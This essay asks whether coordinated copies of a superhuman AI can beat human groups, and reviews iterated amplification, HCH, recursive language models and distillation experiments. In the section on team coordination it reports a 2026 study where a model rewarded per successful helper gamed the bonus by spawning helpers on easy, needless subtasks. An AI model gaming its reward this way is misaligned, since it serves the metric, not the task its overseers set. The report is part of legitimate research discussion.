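# Can coordinated copies of a superhuman AI outperform human groups? Amplification and iterated distillation

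## The claim that copies of a superhuman AI would beat human groups

An AI system is superhuman at a task when it does the task better than the best individual human experts. But groups, such as laboratories, companies, ministries and whole scientific fields, do most important work. Would a system that outperforms every individual also outperform people working together? The usual answer is that it would, because a developer can run many copies of the system and have another copy manage them. Every member of that team, including the manager, would then be better at its role than any human candidate.

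Forecasts of when AI could do the work of research institutes and firms depend on whether that answer is right. Iterated amplification, a line of AI safety research that tries to build stronger systems from many copies of weaker ones, depends on it too. The question has also become practical, since by 2026 developers were giving large teams of copies work that human groups used to do.

### Models, copies and agents

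A model is a large set of numbers, called weights, together with the rules for computing with them. During training, a computer runs the model on an enormous amount of text and other data and adjusts the weights a little at a time to improve the outputs. When training stops, the weights are saved as a file. An operator can load that file onto one set of chips or a thousand sets, and each running instance is a copy.

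All copies have the same weights, and therefore the same skills and general knowledge, but the contents of their context windows differ. A context window is the text that a running model can take into account at one time, including its instructions, any documents it was given and the work so far. Two copies with different documents have different information about the job, and they can share it only by sending messages. An agent is a copy that software runs in a loop, in which it calls tools such as a web browser, reads the results and chooses a next step. Some agents can also start more copies and give them parts of a task.

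Copying is cheap largely because training is so expensive. Training means running the model an immense number of times, so anyone with enough computers to train a model has enough to run a great many copies of it at once. A forum essay, *How large of an army could you make with the first 'human-level' AGIs?*, works out how many. In simplified form the sum is

N = C / (T × r)

where C is the total computation that training used, T is the length of the training run in seconds, and r is the computation a copy needs to do one second's worth of human work. C divided by T is the power of the computer cluster, and N is the number of human-speed workers that the cluster can support. The essay takes r to be about 10^17 operations. A cluster performing 10^25 operations a second could then support a hundred million human-speed workers, or a million copies each running at a hundred times human speed,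 which is roughly the essay's figure for 2050. The error bars are enormous: the 80 per cent interval spans between three and six orders of magnitude, depending on the year.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, expects copies in such numbers much sooner. He projects that by about 2027 the computers used to train a powerful model could run millions of instances of it, each at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed. The instances could work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as humans do, and he calls them collectively a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Hardware projections give some support to the number of instances and their speed, but Amodei includes collaboration in his definition of powerful AI and gives no separate argument for it.

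### Why beating each member is not beating the group

A system can outperform each member of a group and still do worse than the group. Suppose a system solves 80 per cent of the problems in some class, while each of three engineers solves 50 per cent, and the engineers' failures are independent of one another. If the engineers recognise a correct solution when a colleague produces one, the group fails only when all three fail, which happens on one problem in eight. Together they solve 87.5 per cent, more than the system does.

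Real groups are messier, but they do tend to outperform their members. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* collects seven studies, most of which support this. In 1932, Shaw gave logical, spatial and verbal problems to individuals and to groups of four. On the problems that anyone solved, the groups succeeded far more often. Nobody solved the last two problems, but the groups still mostly rejected wrong suggestions, and the person who rejected one was usually not the person who had proposed it. Gordon found in 1924 that the average of many people's guesses at an object's weight was more accurate than the individual guesses, and that larger groups came closer than smaller ones. In 2010, Woolley and colleagues gave groups a range of tasks, from visual puzzles to negotiation. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and this had more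 to do with the members' ability to coordinate than with the average or highest intelligence in the group.

There are exceptions. Thorndike's groups in 1938 beat individuals at solving crosswords but not at making them. In Taylor and Faust's 1952 experiment with twenty questions, groups of four did no better than pairs. McHaney and colleagues found in 2015 that groups whose members had worked together before were better at spotting deception than groups of strangers. Earlier research had found that groups of strangers had no advantage over individuals.

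AI Impacts describes the survey as incomplete, and groups of two or four people solving puzzles are very different from a pharmaceutical company. For large organisations, the survey offers more explanations of why groups can outperform individuals than measurements of how much they do. A big accounting firm completes more audits than one accountant, and a hospital treats more kinds of illness than any one of its doctors. Members of a group also teach one another what they have learned, reject one another's bad ideas, and make random errors that cancel out when averaged.

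A team of copies would have some of these advantages automatically. It can grow as large as the hardware allows, and a system that outperforms each specialist in their own field already has the hospital's range of expertise. Mutual correction and averaging are less certain, because both depend on members making different mistakes, and copies with the same weights may make the same ones.

### Arguments from copying

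The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the general idea "collective superintelligence" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Collective superintelligence*, he defines it as a system made up of many smaller intellects that, as a whole, far outperforms "any current cognitive system" across a wide range of very general domains. Present-day companies and states also count as cognitive systems, so a collective superintelligence would have to far outperform them as well as the best individual.

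According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, a collective intelligence is especially good at tasks that can be split into parts and done in parallel. It improves with more members or better organisation. In the guide's example, someone thinking ten times as fast would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching in parallel would find it only slightly sooner than one. The guide tentatively concludes that a fast mind can do whatever a comparable collective can, except perhaps where the collective's members bring different knowledge and approaches. Copies of one model could be both fast and numerous, but they would not automatically have those differences.

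The AI researcher Richard Ngo applied the idea directly to copies in *AGIs as collectives* (2020). He argued that even if developers trained only one artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI that is competent across a wide range of cognitive tasks, they would have strong incentives to copy it many times and let the copies interact. He called the result a collective AGI, a group of generally intelligent AIs working together much as humans do.

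Later that year, in the superintelligence section of *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo argued that a collective of this kind could be much more capable than the original. Each copy has all the original's skills, and the copies can divide up a task too hard for one of them. They should also eventually work together better than humans do, because coordination draws on skills at which a sufficiently advanced AGI should surpass people. He counted an AGI as superintelligent only if it could outperform all of humanity coordinating globally.

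Ngo also gives reasons for caution in his earlier essay. He thinks that doubling the size of one person's brain would add far more intelligence than adding a second person, because the parts of one brain have developed to fit each other. He adds that a system trained alone and then copied might be hard to train for teamwork, since it is difficult to tell which member's behaviour contributed to the group's success. However, a collective's members can change how they work together, which is far easier than redesigning a brain.

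The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel focuses on managers in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025). He imagines a Google in which copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, replace all 30,000 middle managers. The human Pichai cannot directly oversee 200,000 employees, but only the supply of chips would limit how much an AI Pichai could supervise. The copies would share the firm's aims, so Patel expects the usual conflict of interest between employer and employee to disappear. A firm could also copy whole teams that had worked well together. Patel gives this picture only a 25 per cent chance of being roughly right. Part of it also depends on more than copying, because his central model absorbs what the copies have learned and the models exchange internal representations instead of words. Copies that only send each other messages would have neither advantage.

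Another version of the claim relies on the number of copies, so no single copy has to be superhuman. *The IABIED statement is not literally true*, a reply to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, starts from an AI about as capable as a smart human and argues that billions of copies running at a hundred times human speed would probably soon surpass humanity economically, scientifically and militarily. But the author assumes from the start that the AI is as good at working in large teams as some capable friends of his, which is the point that most needs support.

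### Measuring an AI against a group

In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Ngo (2023) later proposed a scale that covers both individuals and groups. A system is a *t*-AGI if it outperforms most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t* for each task. A one-minute AGI would have to beat most experts at answering questions about a short text. A one-day AGI would have to beat them at running scientific experiments and reviewing papers, a one-month AGI at founding a startup or writing a new operating system, and a one-year AGI at nearly everything.

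He then adds a second variable, group size. A (*t*,*n*)-AGI beats any group of *n* people working together on a task for time *t*. He writes that he typically thinks of superintelligence as a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, which is his 2020 standard with a time limit added.

In this notation, a system that beats any one person at year-long tasks is a (1 year, 1)-AGI. One that beats any company of a thousand people over the same year is a (1 year, 1,000)-AGI. The definitions don't imply that a system that meets the first standard also meets the second. Ngo deliberately leaves open how many copies a system may use. He expects that an AI able to do a task will almost always be able to do it using a negligible share of the world's computing power. A thousand copies under a coordinator (the person or copy that divides a task, assigns the parts and combines the results) could therefore count as one system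 and together qualify as a (1 year, 1,000)-AGI.

Whether they would pass depends on how well the work can be divided, and Ngo is optimistic that it can be. Some projects take people much longer than a year, and his example is the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. But he thinks such projects can almost always be broken into subtasks that don't require the full context, though he grants that having it often helps.

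One commenter on the essay was not persuaded, citing their experience helping to design a new kind of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. After a month or two, the commenter had developed a set of interconnected concepts specific to that device and could immediately list the consequences of a proposed change. The commenter doubted that text in a context window could replace knowledge that learning has built into the weights. Ngo answered that "spend a month doing novel R&D for lidar" is a one-month task, so his framework already predicts that it will take a one-month AGI. That seems right as a point about definitions, but it does not tell us whether a series of copies, each starting from the last one's written notes, could complete the month's work.

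### The substitution argument

The common argument for copying amounts to replacing the members of a human group one by one, so it can be called the "substitution argument". Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* makes a similar argument, but the numbered form here is a reconstruction and should not be attributed to him. The argument starts with a human group that does intellectual work and a superhuman AI system.

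1. Each member's work is a task that the system does better than that member.
2. Enough copies of the system are available to fill every seat.
3. The group's work divides into parts that separate copies can do.
4. Coordinating the group is itself a task that the system does better than the human coordinator.
5. Combining the parts does not lose the advantage that each copy has over the person it replaces.

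Therefore a team of copies, with a further copy as coordinator, beats the human group.

If the premises hold, the conclusion if anything understates the copies' advantage. The copies need not match the human group's structure or size, and they may run much faster than people. The human group also gives the argument some support, since its members have already found one way to divide the work.

Each premise could still fail. A member of the human group may contribute something that no test of the system covers, such as years of experience with one particular machine. Copies may be too few or too expensive to run, especially if the system is superhuman only when it uses a lot of computation on every answer. The work may consist of steps that must be done one after another, just as a billion people with one second each could not solve an olympiad problem that one person with 31 years probably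 could. A system that is good at solving problems may not be good at managing other problem-solvers, particularly if it has only trained alone. And the advantage may be lost when the copies' work is combined, because messages get garbled, because sending them takes time, or because copies with the same weights make the same mistakes and approve them in each other's work.

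## How amplification gets more from many copies than from one

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) described precisely how a team of copies could work. They wanted to train AI systems on tasks too complicated for a person to perform or judge, such as setting economic policy, rather than to beat human groups. This required better answers than a person could give alone, so they proposed having a person get help from several copies of the model being trained. Getting better answers from a model in this way is called amplification.

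### One round of amplification

Call the person H and the model X. Christiano and colleagues write Amplify^H(X) for the team made up of H and several copies of X. The team answers a question Q in four steps:

1. H reads Q and writes a subquestion Q₁ whose answer would help.
2. A copy of X answers it, which gives A₁ = X(Q₁).
3. H reads A₁, writes the next subquestion, and continues until there are *k* answers.
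4. H writes the final answer, A = H(Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Q*ₖ*, A*ₖ*).

H is the coordinator, and each copy is a helper that works on a part H assigns. The helpers work independently, so one learns what another has found only if H includes it in the subquestion it gives that helper.

Their worked example is a choice between two designs for a city's public transport. Training a model to imitate human judgments would reproduce their flaws, and training it on real outcomes would mean waiting ten years for each data point. So H asks one copy to compare how useful the designs are, another to compare total costs, and another to look for risks. Suppose the copies reply that the first design serves more commuters, costs a fifth more and depends on a tunnel through unstable ground. H then has to decide how much the extra journeys are worth and how much risk the city should accept, which are partly value judgments.

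Another copy of X could take this last step too. Christiano and colleagues argue that it would do better than a copy asked for a verdict straight away, because it would have the three subanswers to work from. That seems right if the subanswers are mostly correct, or if the final copy can tell when they are not. A wrong cost estimate, stated confidently, could leave it worse off than no estimate.

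The helpers' questions can be split again. Comparing the costs means estimating construction, maintenance, and disruption to the city, and deciding how to weigh immediate spending against later spending. Estimating construction costs means finding comparable projects and working out how this one differs. In a single round, though, one copy answers the whole cost question by itself.

H's job changes as X improves. At the start of training, X answers at random and H does all the thinking. Later, H mostly coordinates. Once X is very capable, copies of it can also choose the subquestions and combine the answers, so they fill every role, as in the substitution argument. In the 2018 training experiments, a hand-written program already played the part of H. The authors keep a human in the process because they have no external measure of a good answer, so the model has to learn what people want from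 the way H combines the answers. Where such a measure exists, they accept that an AI could search for whatever method works best.

### Is a team of copies easier to run than a team of people?

All of this depends on what Christiano and colleagues call their key assumption, that several copies of X coordinated by a person can do better than one copy. According to OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), the person must be able to break a task into clear smaller components and carry out very small instances of it, such as judging whether one line in a log file is suspicious. Whether hard problems can be broken up this way is disputed in a separate literature.

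The authors support their assumption by pointing out that human organisations often far outperform individuals, and they give three reasons why copies should be easier to coordinate than people. But their assumption compares a team of copies with a single copy, whereas the substitution argument compares the team with a human group. The reasons look weaker for that second comparison.

The gain may be small. If ten copies together do only 10 per cent better than one, X can still learn from their answers, which are better than its own. But whether the system can beat a group depends on the size of the gain. In the earlier example of the three engineers, a 10 per cent improvement takes the system from 80 to 88 per cent, just above the engineers' 87.5, and a fourth engineer of the same kind would take the group to almost 94. Small gains could accumulate over about 25 rounds into a tenfold improvement,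 if each newly trained model kept the whole gain and each new team added another 10 per cent on some open-ended measure. The argument would then depend on the training step as well as on the team.

**Copies can work in sequence**, each starting when the one before it has finished, so the team can also do tasks that are hard to do in parallel. In OpenAI's example of defending a computer network, one helper considers attacks on the servers, another considers attacks on the routers, and a third waits for both before considering how those attacks might interact. The wait only uses computer time during training, but it would reduce performance against a human group with a deadline, which Ngo's (*t*,*n*) standard includes. Copies that run at fifty times human speed could do in one day fifty steps that would each take a person a day, which would more than make up for the wait in many projects. People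 can also work in sequence, so the copies' advantage here would come from their speed, which a single fast copy would also have.

Human organisations lose effort to politics, conflicting preferences and badly designed incentives. Christiano and colleagues expect copies of an AI to avoid this because developers train every copy solely to solve the problem it receives. But training can go wrong. In *Recursive Agent Optimization*, Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) trained a model to delegate to copies of itself. When they gave it a bonus for each helper that succeeded, it learned to launch large numbers of helpers on easy, unnecessary subtasks, and its success rate on the real task fell sharply. A bonus for the *share* of helpers that succeeded avoided the problem. Even a well-trained helper will answer the wrong question if the coordinator phrases it badly.

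Ajeya Cotra's summary of the method, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, compares H to a chief executive, who can produce orders of magnitude more in a day by delegating to a large team. Her example is a personal assistant who gives one copy the meeting schedule, another the client's lunch order and a third the client's budget, tasks that hardly affect one another. Delegation clearly gets more of these tasks done, but that is weak evidence that a team can solve a problem too hard for any of its members, as research laboratories often must.

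### What repeated amplification can reach

*Capability amplification* (Christiano, 2016) had already posed the problem in a more general form, which is how to use a policy A (any rule that turns inputs into outputs) to build a better policy A⁺, even if A⁺ needs far more computation. Suppose A can't correctly answer whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water. A person with twenty seconds and access to A can ask it how to quantify solubility, how much salt dissolves in a litre of water (360 grams) and how much sugar does (2 kilograms), and then reply that sugar is about six times as soluble. A could supply the facts but had not combined them. Present-day models often combine such facts without help by writing out intermediate steps before they answer, so a team of copies now has to improve on a much stronger single copy.

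Christiano defines reachability to describe what repeated amplification can achieve. A policy C is reachable from a policy A if amplifying A produces a policy at least as good as C, or if C is reachable from some intermediate policy B that is reachable from A. An obstruction divides all policies into a lower and an upper set, such that amplification cannot raise any policy in the lower set to the level of any policy in the upper set.

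In his artificial example of an obstruction, a person's brain holds a random yes-or-no function of strings of bits, and the only way to learn a value is to read the string to that person at one bit a second. If the amplification procedure lasts N seconds, it cannot find the value for a string longer than N bits, no matter how many copies take part or how often they repeat the step. The engineer with years of experience on one particular machine may be a practical case, if that knowledge takes longer to extract than the project lasts.

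A harder example is writing a very good textbook on general relativity with a team whose members each work for one day and have never encountered calculus. A day may be too short for any of them to understand the theory. The understanding would then have to be spread over many people, who together somehow correctly explain a theory that none of them understands. Christiano writes that this "sounds like a hard problem." In most human groups that write physics textbooks, at least one person understands the physics. A superhuman copy starts with far more knowledge than these imaginary workers, but on a new and large enough subject, its context window could limit it much as the single day limits them.

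### HCH, the limit of the process

Suppose amplification starts from a policy that never replies. The first step gives H working alone, the next gives H with helpers that act like H, and the next gives those helpers their own helpers. Under some technical conditions, the sequence converges to something very close to an idealised process called HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH*, first posted in January 2016, describes a man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine, so Hugh consults an imitation of himself, which consults another, and so on without end. Christiano meant HCH as a precise definition of a person's considered judgment, and nobody could literally build it.

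Readers of the post asked how such a chain ever produces an answer. It does if each Hugh answers the questions he can and splits the rest into easier ones, but not if every Hugh passes the question on unchanged. If the Hughs don't break questions down this way, the definition may have several solutions. One commenter imagined an answer so persuasive that every Hugh who reads it repeats it. Christiano agreed that bad solutions are possible and that someone would have to rule them out.

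A finite tree shows how quickly the numbers grow. If everyone asks five subquestions and there are six levels below the top, the tree contains

1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 + 15,625 = (5⁷ − 1) / 4 = 19,531

people, or nodes. Four fifths of them are on the bottom level, where they get no help. If each spends 15 minutes, the tree does about 4,900 hours of work, or nearly two and a half working years. When everyone can ask all five subquestions at once, the final answer arrives after seven quarter-hours. When each subquestion depends on the answer to the one before, only one person in the whole tree can work at a time, and the same job takes about 200 days around the clock.

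The 15 minutes come from *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* by Ought, a non-profit research organisation that was looking for ways to amplify human workers who each had very little time. Ought notes that a mistake by the person at the top makes the whole answer wrong, while a mistake lower down may do so if the people who use that result aren't careful. At one mistake per thousand people, a tree of 19,531 people would contain about twenty mistakes.

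In the version described so far, known as weak HCH, a helper answers one question and then disappears. Strong HCH allows follow-up questions to the same helper. Its messages can also contain pointers, which are references to data or to other helpers that the recipient can pass on without opening. Ought's example is a list of a million items. Nobody can read it in 15 minutes, so a plain tree of questions and answers cannot sort it, but workers with pointers can pass the list around while each looks at a few entries. With pointers, the system can in principle carry out any computation, because each worker could perform one step of a simple computer. A group of people with pencils and enough time could do the same. This result does not establish how many workers a real problem would take.

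Copies have an advantage over people in handling follow-up questions. Ought remarks that nobody can save a human worker's state of mind and return to it later, so a different worker would have to continue from written notes. With a copy, the coordinator can save the entire context and restart from it as often as it likes.

A commenter asked Christiano how much a tree of people with ten levels could do if each person had one day and could put ten questions to the next level. Such a tree would contain about 1.1 billion people and do three million years of work. Christiano guessed that it could get roughly from no calculus to general relativity, at least with pointers, but added that most people were less optimistic. The commenter replied that one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus.

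### Models that call themselves

By 2025, researchers could test related schemes on real tasks. The simplest is close to weak HCH. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) defines a recursive model as one that can pause, pass a subquestion to a fresh run of itself, and then continue with only the returned answer added to its context.

Strong HCH has a counterpart too. In the most elaborate scheme in *Capability amplification*, the input sits in an external memory, and the leader runs programs on it and starts other agents instead of reading it directly. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a very similar system. It stores the input, which may be millions of words long, as a variable in a Python session. The top model receives only basic facts about the input, such as its length and a short extract. It writes code that searches the input, cuts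 it into pieces and calls a helper on each piece, often in a loop, so a few lines can launch thousands of calls. The answers go into other variables, so they don't fill up the top model's context window.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on four tasks. BrowseComp-Plus has questions whose answers are scattered over 1,000 documents, and CodeQA has questions about large collections of program code. OOLONG requires classifying nearly every entry in a long list and adding up the results, while OOLONG-Pairs involves nearly every pair of entries. At depth 0 the model has the Python session but no helpers, at depth 1 it has helpers, and at greater depths the helpers can have their own helpers.

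| Model and task (score, %) | Model alone | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, BrowseComp-Plus | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| GPT-5, CodeQA | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5, OOLONG | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5, OOLONG-Pairs | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, BrowseComp-Plus | 0.0 | 46.0 | 44.7 | 68.0 | 68.7 |
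| Qwen3-Coder, CodeQA | 20.0 | 66.0 | 56.0 | 54.0 | 44.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG | 36.0 | 43.5 | 48.0 | 26.0 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG-Pairs | 0.1 | 17.3 | 23.1 | 19.0 | 21.1 |

The jump from "model alone" to depth 0, which adds no helpers, is often the largest in the row. GPT-5 alone scores zero on BrowseComp-Plus because the documents don't fit in its context window. It scores 88 per cent once it can search them with code, and helpers add only three or four points. Helpers matter much more on the two OOLONG tasks, where the model has to understand every entry and can't rely on a keyword search.

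GPT-5's helpers were also not copies, because the experimenters used the smaller GPT-5-mini to save money. Qwen3-Coder did call itself, with mixed results. Helpers improved both of its OOLONG scores at depth 1, but each additional level lowered its CodeQA score. Zhang and colleagues attribute the problems with deeper trees to syntax errors in the model's code, which spread once the helpers were writing code too.

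A further test used problems made of interdependent subproblems. GPT-5.2 alone solved 38.7 per cent, and the recursive version solved 50.6 per cent. The score on chess problems rose from 36.6 to 93 per cent, but the score on mathematics fell from 26 to 5.6 per cent. When the experimenters added hints on how to divide the problems, the overall score reached 65.6 per cent and the mathematics score rose to 32 per cent. Because the underlying model was the same throughout, much of the difference came from how well it split the work.

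Later comparisons have been less favourable. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), a replication with two other models, found that deeper recursion produced redundant calls, badly formatted output and long delays. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) reported that GPT-5 scored 59 per cent alone and 64 per cent as a recursive language model on a set of OOLONG problems, while an ordinary coding agent scored 72 per cent. *SEER* (2026) tested a small model that Zhang and colleagues had trained for recursion. It scored 42.6 on seven question-answering tasks, while the original model scored 52.3 when it read the text directly.

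*Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (2026) found that the recursive method was strong on OOLONG but weaker on questions that span several documents. It attributes this weakness to having one model at the top reconcile everything the helpers send back. A hybrid in which helpers also shared their findings with each other did best on both.

Most of these systems used models that nobody had trained to delegate. Gandhi and colleagues did train one, and their helpers are true copies. Each node of the tree receives the reward

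R = s + λ × (average s of its own helpers)

where s measures success at the node's own task and λ sets the size of the delegation bonus, which was zero in two of the three main experiments. In a crafting game where items have to be built from other items, they trained only on problems of medium difficulty. On hard ones, the recursive model then succeeded 88 per cent of the time, and a model trained to work alone succeeded 20 per cent of the time, although its context window was large enough for the whole task. Part of the advantage came from richer training. In a separate test, scoring each helper on its own subtask instead of on the overall result raised success from 79 to 89 per cent.

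The team also used more computation. On hard crafting problems that both models solved, it took 2.8 times as many steps but finished 2.5 times sooner, because most helpers ran in parallel. On research questions that require a chain of web searches, success rose from 24 to 40 per cent. Only 1.6 per cent of the delegated tasks on these questions ran in parallel, and the team took about 18 times as long on those that both models answered. Copies can work in sequence, as Christiano and colleagues said, but the work then takes much longer.

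Gandhi and colleagues add that their subtasks were mostly smaller versions of the main task. A laboratory or software company also needs members who do different kinds of work, such as finding sources, running experiments and checking other people's work. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026), which builds on Gandhi and colleagues' method, treats splitting a task, solving the parts and evaluating the results as three abilities of one model. It gives evidence that each ability needs its own training signal. Rewarding the model for better splitting helped most when the subtasks depended on one another.

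## How distillation trains one model to match the team

Gandhi and colleagues' model still needs its team whenever it runs. Iterated amplification uses the team only to produce training data. A person and several copies of a model answer many questions together, and a new model then learns to give the same answers by itself, a step called distillation. Copies of the new model become the helpers in the next team, and the process repeats.

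### The loop

Write X(n) for the model after n rounds. Then

X(n+1) = Distil(Amplify^H(X(n)))

where Amplify^H(X) is again the person H working with several copies of X. H stays the same in every round, and only the helpers change. As in the sequence that leads to HCH, X(1) imitates H working alone and X(2) imitates H with helpers that act like H.

Suppose H always asks five subquestions and every distillation is perfect. X(2) then does the work of six people, X(3) of 31, and X(7) of the tree of 19,531 people described earlier. But nobody has to run that tree. Each training answer takes one coordinator and five copies, because each copy can already do the work of a smaller tree.

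This step is unnecessary if a team of superhuman copies already beats the human group. If the team falls short, the loop can supply it with better members. The new model also uses less compute, since it directly answers questions that took the old team many calls.

### The 2018 experiments

In practice the rounds blend into one another. Christiano and colleagues ran four processes in parallel:

1. H answers a sample of questions with the help of copies of X, and a program records each subquestion and final answer.
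2. A second model, H′, learns from these records to predict what H would do.
3. H′ takes over as coordinator and, with copies of X, answers many more questions.
4. X learns to give the final answers from step 3 directly, without the subquestions.

H′ stands in for H because a person's time is expensive. It has less to learn than X, since it only needs to learn which subquestion to ask next and how to combine the answers. But its training can never stop, because as X improves, H′ has to respond to subanswers unlike any in the earlier records.

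The experiments used five small algorithmic tasks. A hand-written program stood in for H. It could not see a whole problem at once, but it could look up single facts about the problem, such as whether a link joins two points in a network. It had to get the rest from copies of X.

| Task | Question | Queries to H |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after *k* repetitions of the same shuffle? | 7,000 |
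| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable defined in terms of other variables? | 6,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group of connected points containing this one? | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from one point of a network to another? | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do the values of a function add up to over all inputs that match a pattern? | 10,000 |

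Problems started at size 8 and grew by a step, up to size 64, whenever X could predict at least 85 per cent of its training answers. X learned all five tasks, at worst somewhat more slowly than a model trained on the correct answers. Training on correct answers took tens of millions of labelled examples, whereas amplification took 6,000 to 24,000 queries to the decomposing program.

The method needs less outside guidance but more computation. Producing one training answer takes three to ten calls to both X and H′. X then trains on that answer about ten times before the program discards it, so producing the answers takes about as much computation as learning from them. This roughly doubles the total computation per question.

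The shortest-path problem best shows what distillation adds. To find the first step on a route, the program runs a copy of X on the same question. It then gets a second suggestion, either from another copy or by picking a neighbouring point at random, and keeps whichever seems closer to the destination. An ordinary recursive procedure like this would never finish, because the question never gets any smaller. It works in training because each answer only has to be slightly better than the current model's, and the next model starts from that improvement.

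Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that this establishes little. Because a program stood in for a person, the experiments give no evidence on whether people can split up interesting real problems, or whether a model could learn the messy ways they might do it. A computer could work out the right answers to all five tasks, which made the comparison possible, but the method is meant for tasks where nobody can. The training questions also covered every subquestion the program would ask. In a real application someone would have to arrange that, since a model trained only on whole questions may be bad at answering subquestions. They also suspect that in many important applications X would have to learn from a reward based on the team's judgments rather than by imitation, which would make training less predictable.

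### Search and the rules of a game

The same loop had already worked in board games. In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) introduced expert iteration and tested it on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Their method pairs an "apprentice", a neural network that picks moves quickly, with an "expert", a tree search that plays out thousands of continuations before choosing. The network learns to imitate the search, then guides the next search towards promising moves.

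Both halves of the loop worked well. After training on the choices of a search that ran 10,000 simulations per move, the network alone won 87 of 162 games against that search. A search guided by the network then won 97 per cent of its games against the unguided version, although running the network halved its speed. Doubling the unguided search's simulations produced a win rate of only 56 per cent, so in this case learning from the search's results helped far more than adding more of the same search.

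One version of the network learned only which move the search had chosen. Another learned how the search had divided its simulations among all the moves, and so also learned which alternatives were nearly as good. The two versions predicted the chosen move about equally often, but the second was stronger by about 50 Elo points, enough to win roughly 57 per cent of games between them.

According to Anthony and colleagues, progress in each round depends on how much better the expert is than the apprentice and how close the new apprentice comes to the expert. The first limits how much the apprentice can improve in that round. The same applies when the expert is a team of copies.

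AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength in chess, Go and shogi, has the same structure. As *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) describes it, tree search improves on the network's moves, and the network learns from the games that the search plays against itself. The search is the amplification step, and the network's training is the distillation step. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* explains that such a process stops at a fixed point, where the network already predicts whatever the search would conclude.

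AlphaZero, however, has an external objective, because the rules of a game determine who has won. Even if the network starts out bad, a search that reaches the end of a game gets a correct result, and training on these results corrects the network. Amplification has no such objective, so if H weighs the risks of a transport plan badly, every later model inherits the fault. AlphaZero is therefore strong evidence that the loop can improve from random to superhuman play when there is an external objective, but much weaker evidence about tasks without one.

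### How small errors multiply

The essay *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* criticises the scheme on other grounds but raises no real objection to distillation, mentioning only that it may add small errors. These can matter a great deal when each round builds on the one before.

Take permutation powering. A permutation σ is a fixed shuffle of, say, 64 items, and σᵏ(x) is the place where item x ends up after k shuffles. The coordinator halves the problem:

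σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))

To apply the shuffle 64 times, it asks one copy where x is after 32 shuffles, then asks another where that answer ends up after 32 more. Both answers must be right. A shuffle never sends two items to the same place, so a wrong answer halfway makes the final answer wrong unless a second mistake cancels the first.

If each base answer is right with probability p, independently of the others, accuracy is p² after one doubling, p⁴ after two, and p to the power 2ᵈ after d doublings. For p = 0.99 this gives

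| Doublings | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 99.0 | 98.0 | 96.1 | 92.3 | 85.1 | 72.5 | 52.6 |

After six doublings, 0.99⁶⁴ is about 53 per cent, little better than a coin toss on whether the answer is right.

In the 2018 experiments, the base answers were always correct because the program looked up single shuffles directly. Distillation introduced the errors. If each new model reproduces the team's answers correctly 99 per cent of the time, accuracy after six doublings is 0.99⁶³, again about 53 per cent. With 99.9 per cent fidelity, it would be 94 per cent.

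Christiano and colleagues saw a mild form of this. X was always less accurate than the team it imitated, and at each depth the team was slightly less accurate than X had been one level down. X still learned the task. The calculation assumes that a model's errors are passed on permanently, but several things can prevent that.

**Retraining** is probably the main one in these experiments. The program keeps replacing the training answers with new ones from the current X. When X gets better at applying the shuffle twice, the training answers for applying it four times improve, then those for eight, and so on. A system that distilled once per level and moved on would have no such chance to correct errors in earlier levels.

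A network can also learn the right rule from data that contains mistakes. If a few of its thousands of training answers are wrong at random, it will tend to learn the rule that fits the rest. In 2018 this was never enough to make X better than its current teacher. It also doesn't help when the team makes the same mistake every time, as copies with the same weights may, because the network then learns the mistake as part of the pattern.

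The remaining defence is to check the answers. Suppose a checker catches nine out of ten wrong base answers and has a copy redo them. The error rate falls from 1 per cent to about 0.1 per cent, and accuracy after six doublings rises from 53 to about 94 per cent. The hand-written coordinator also did some checking, returning a question mark instead of a guess when the subanswers were inconsistent. How much a checker helps with harder work depends on whether it can detect mistakes that the workers can't avoid.

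### Distilling teams of language models

By 2025 researchers were distilling teams of language models. In *Chain-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) recorded runs of OAgents, an existing system in which several agents plan, search the web, write code and criticise the results. They noted which agent acted at each step, what it was working from and what it produced, and joined these records into a single transcript. They then trained one model to continue such transcripts, taking the roles of planner, searcher and critic in turn.

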